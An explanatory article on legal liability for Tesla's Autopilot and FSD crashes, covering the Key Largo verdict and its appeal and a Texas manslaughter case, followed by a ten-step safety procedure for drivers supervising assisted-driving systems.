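The most important American verdict so far concerns Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. On 25 April 2019, a man was driving his Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, ran a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

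The driver settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let others go to trial. She found that a reasonable jury could conclude that Tesla had shown "reckless disregard of human life" in developing its product for profit (Fortune, 2025). The plaintiffs could therefore seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company, in addition to compensation. Fortune later learned from a court filing that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

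In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the damages against Tesla were $19.5 million for the estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages for the two to share. Tesla owed $243 million despite having only a third of the fault because of the punitive damages. It asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that the car was not defective and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Bloom refused in February 2026.

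Tesla's appeal was still pending that summer in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to a legal duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. If the court does neither, they want punitive damages limited to three times the compensation, Electrek reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would cut punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million and the total award to about $170 million.

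The verdict weakens the idea that the driver bears all the blame, since the jury held Tesla partly responsible even though the driver admitted he was wrong to be distracted. But it offers drivers little protection, because the jury still assigned this driver most of the fault. It is also a jury's judgement about an older product in a 2019 car, so it can't establish that FSD (Supervised) is defective.

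The driver alone can face criminal charges after a crash. When a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, prosecutors charged its 44-year-old driver with manslaughter. The driver, who had been delivering food, told investigators that he had the car in self-driving mode, changed the music on the touchscreen and "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). Medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and he had no alcohol or common street drugs in his system.

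The car's data contradict part of his account. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports investigators' allegations from court records. The system had driven him to several deliveries that day without trouble. Shortly before the crash, he overrode it with the accelerator and rolled through a stop sign. The car was supposed to turn left, but the steering wheel turned right. Within six seconds the pedal was all the way down, and the car reached 73 mph and left the ground before it hit the house. Reuters adds that this speed was more than twice the limit and that nobody had touched the brake in the preceding minute. Investigators found no mechanical fault, but they found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid".

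If these records are accurate, the driving software did not choose that speed. They don't show why he pressed the pedal, and a person who loses consciousness can press down with a foot. The reason matters legally because manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness. The searches might suggest that he wanted the car to go faster, but wanting a less cautious car is very different from pressing the accelerator to the floor on a residential street.

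Even if the driver was at fault, the car's design is still open to question. A car that detects it is on a residential street could block acceleration to 73 mph, but drivers need to be able to override the software when it is wrong, for example to get off a railway crossing. The victim's family has sued both the driver and Tesla for negligence, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026), so a civil court may have to divide the blame as the Florida jury did.

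Having the system on is not a defence for an owner who crashes. The car's records may show what the driver was doing second by second. If a court also blames the carmaker, that ruling may come years later.

### A procedure for the driver

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. Each step addresses a fault that has occurred on the road or a measured weakness in how people supervise.

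1. Before setting off, decide whether you are fit to drive the whole trip by hand. If you have been drinking, or are ill or short of sleep, don't rely on the system to make up for it. BlueCruise did not save the people whom an impaired driver hit in Philadelphia. If sleepiness comes on during the trip, leave the system on while you look for the nearest safe place to stop, then stop.

2. Put the phone out of reach and enter the destination while parked. Holding a device lengthened takeovers by 1.33 seconds on average, which is 137 feet at 70 mph.

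3. Switch the system on when the road is clear to see and the traffic is ordinary. Leave it off in low sun, fog or blowing dust, the conditions behind NHTSA's visibility inquiry, and don't count on a warning from the car.

4. Watch the road ahead and choose, for each hazard, the point where you would start to brake. If the car has not started by then, brake. Many of the drivers who crashed in Volvo's experiment were looking at the obstacle and expected the car to act. At 45 mph, gentle braking takes about 265 feet and hard braking about 95, so a driver who decides to act when gentle braking should have begun has 170 feet, or 2.6 seconds, to respond. The average takeover from a Level 2 system took 2.14 seconds. Waiting one more second to see what the car will do uses up the margin, and so does a phone in the hand.

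5. At a red light, keep a foot over the brake until the light turns green, even though the car has stopped. Some Teslas stopped correctly and then drove into the junction on red. Before a junction, check that the car is in the right lane for its route, since going straight from a turn-only lane has survived at least one recall.

6. Take over early at railway crossings, roadworks, closed lanes, stopped school buses, flooded roads, and wherever police are directing traffic. Self-driving cars have made mistakes at all of these. Several were Waymo's, and Tesla's software may do better or worse, but an unnecessary takeover costs a few seconds of effort. Use the brake where it is safe to slow down. On Autopilot, turning the wheel can cancel the steering and leave the cruise control on. Don't use the accelerator to hurry the car along, because you may then be overriding its decision to slow down.

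7. On a long drive, steer by hand for a few minutes every half hour, and do some whole trips by hand each week. Short breaks restored attention in laboratory tests, and Bainbridge recommended regular manual control to keep skills fresh. No study has established how much hand driving is enough, so these intervals are a guess.

8. Install a recall update promptly, but consider waiting a week for one that only adds features. Tesla withdrew FSD Beta 10.3 about a day after releasing it, so a short delay would have avoided its false braking. Waiting won't protect against rare faults, which take months to appear. After any update, start with familiar roads in daylight and pay particular attention where the old version did well, because that is where you will least expect trouble. Don't relax after a few good weeks. By the rule of three, 500 miles without a dangerous failure can't rule out one every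 167 miles.

9. If the car does something dangerous, save the video once you have parked, note the place and the software version, and report it to NHTSA or the national authority. Owners' complaints helped start the inquiry into red lights, and the version number is what outsiders most often lack.

10. Stop using the system if you notice that you no longer watch. Warning signs include nudging the wheel to silence a reminder without looking up, or being unable to remember the last few junctions. Driving by hand with automatic emergency braking on is then the better choice, because it keeps the software's help without depending on your supervision.
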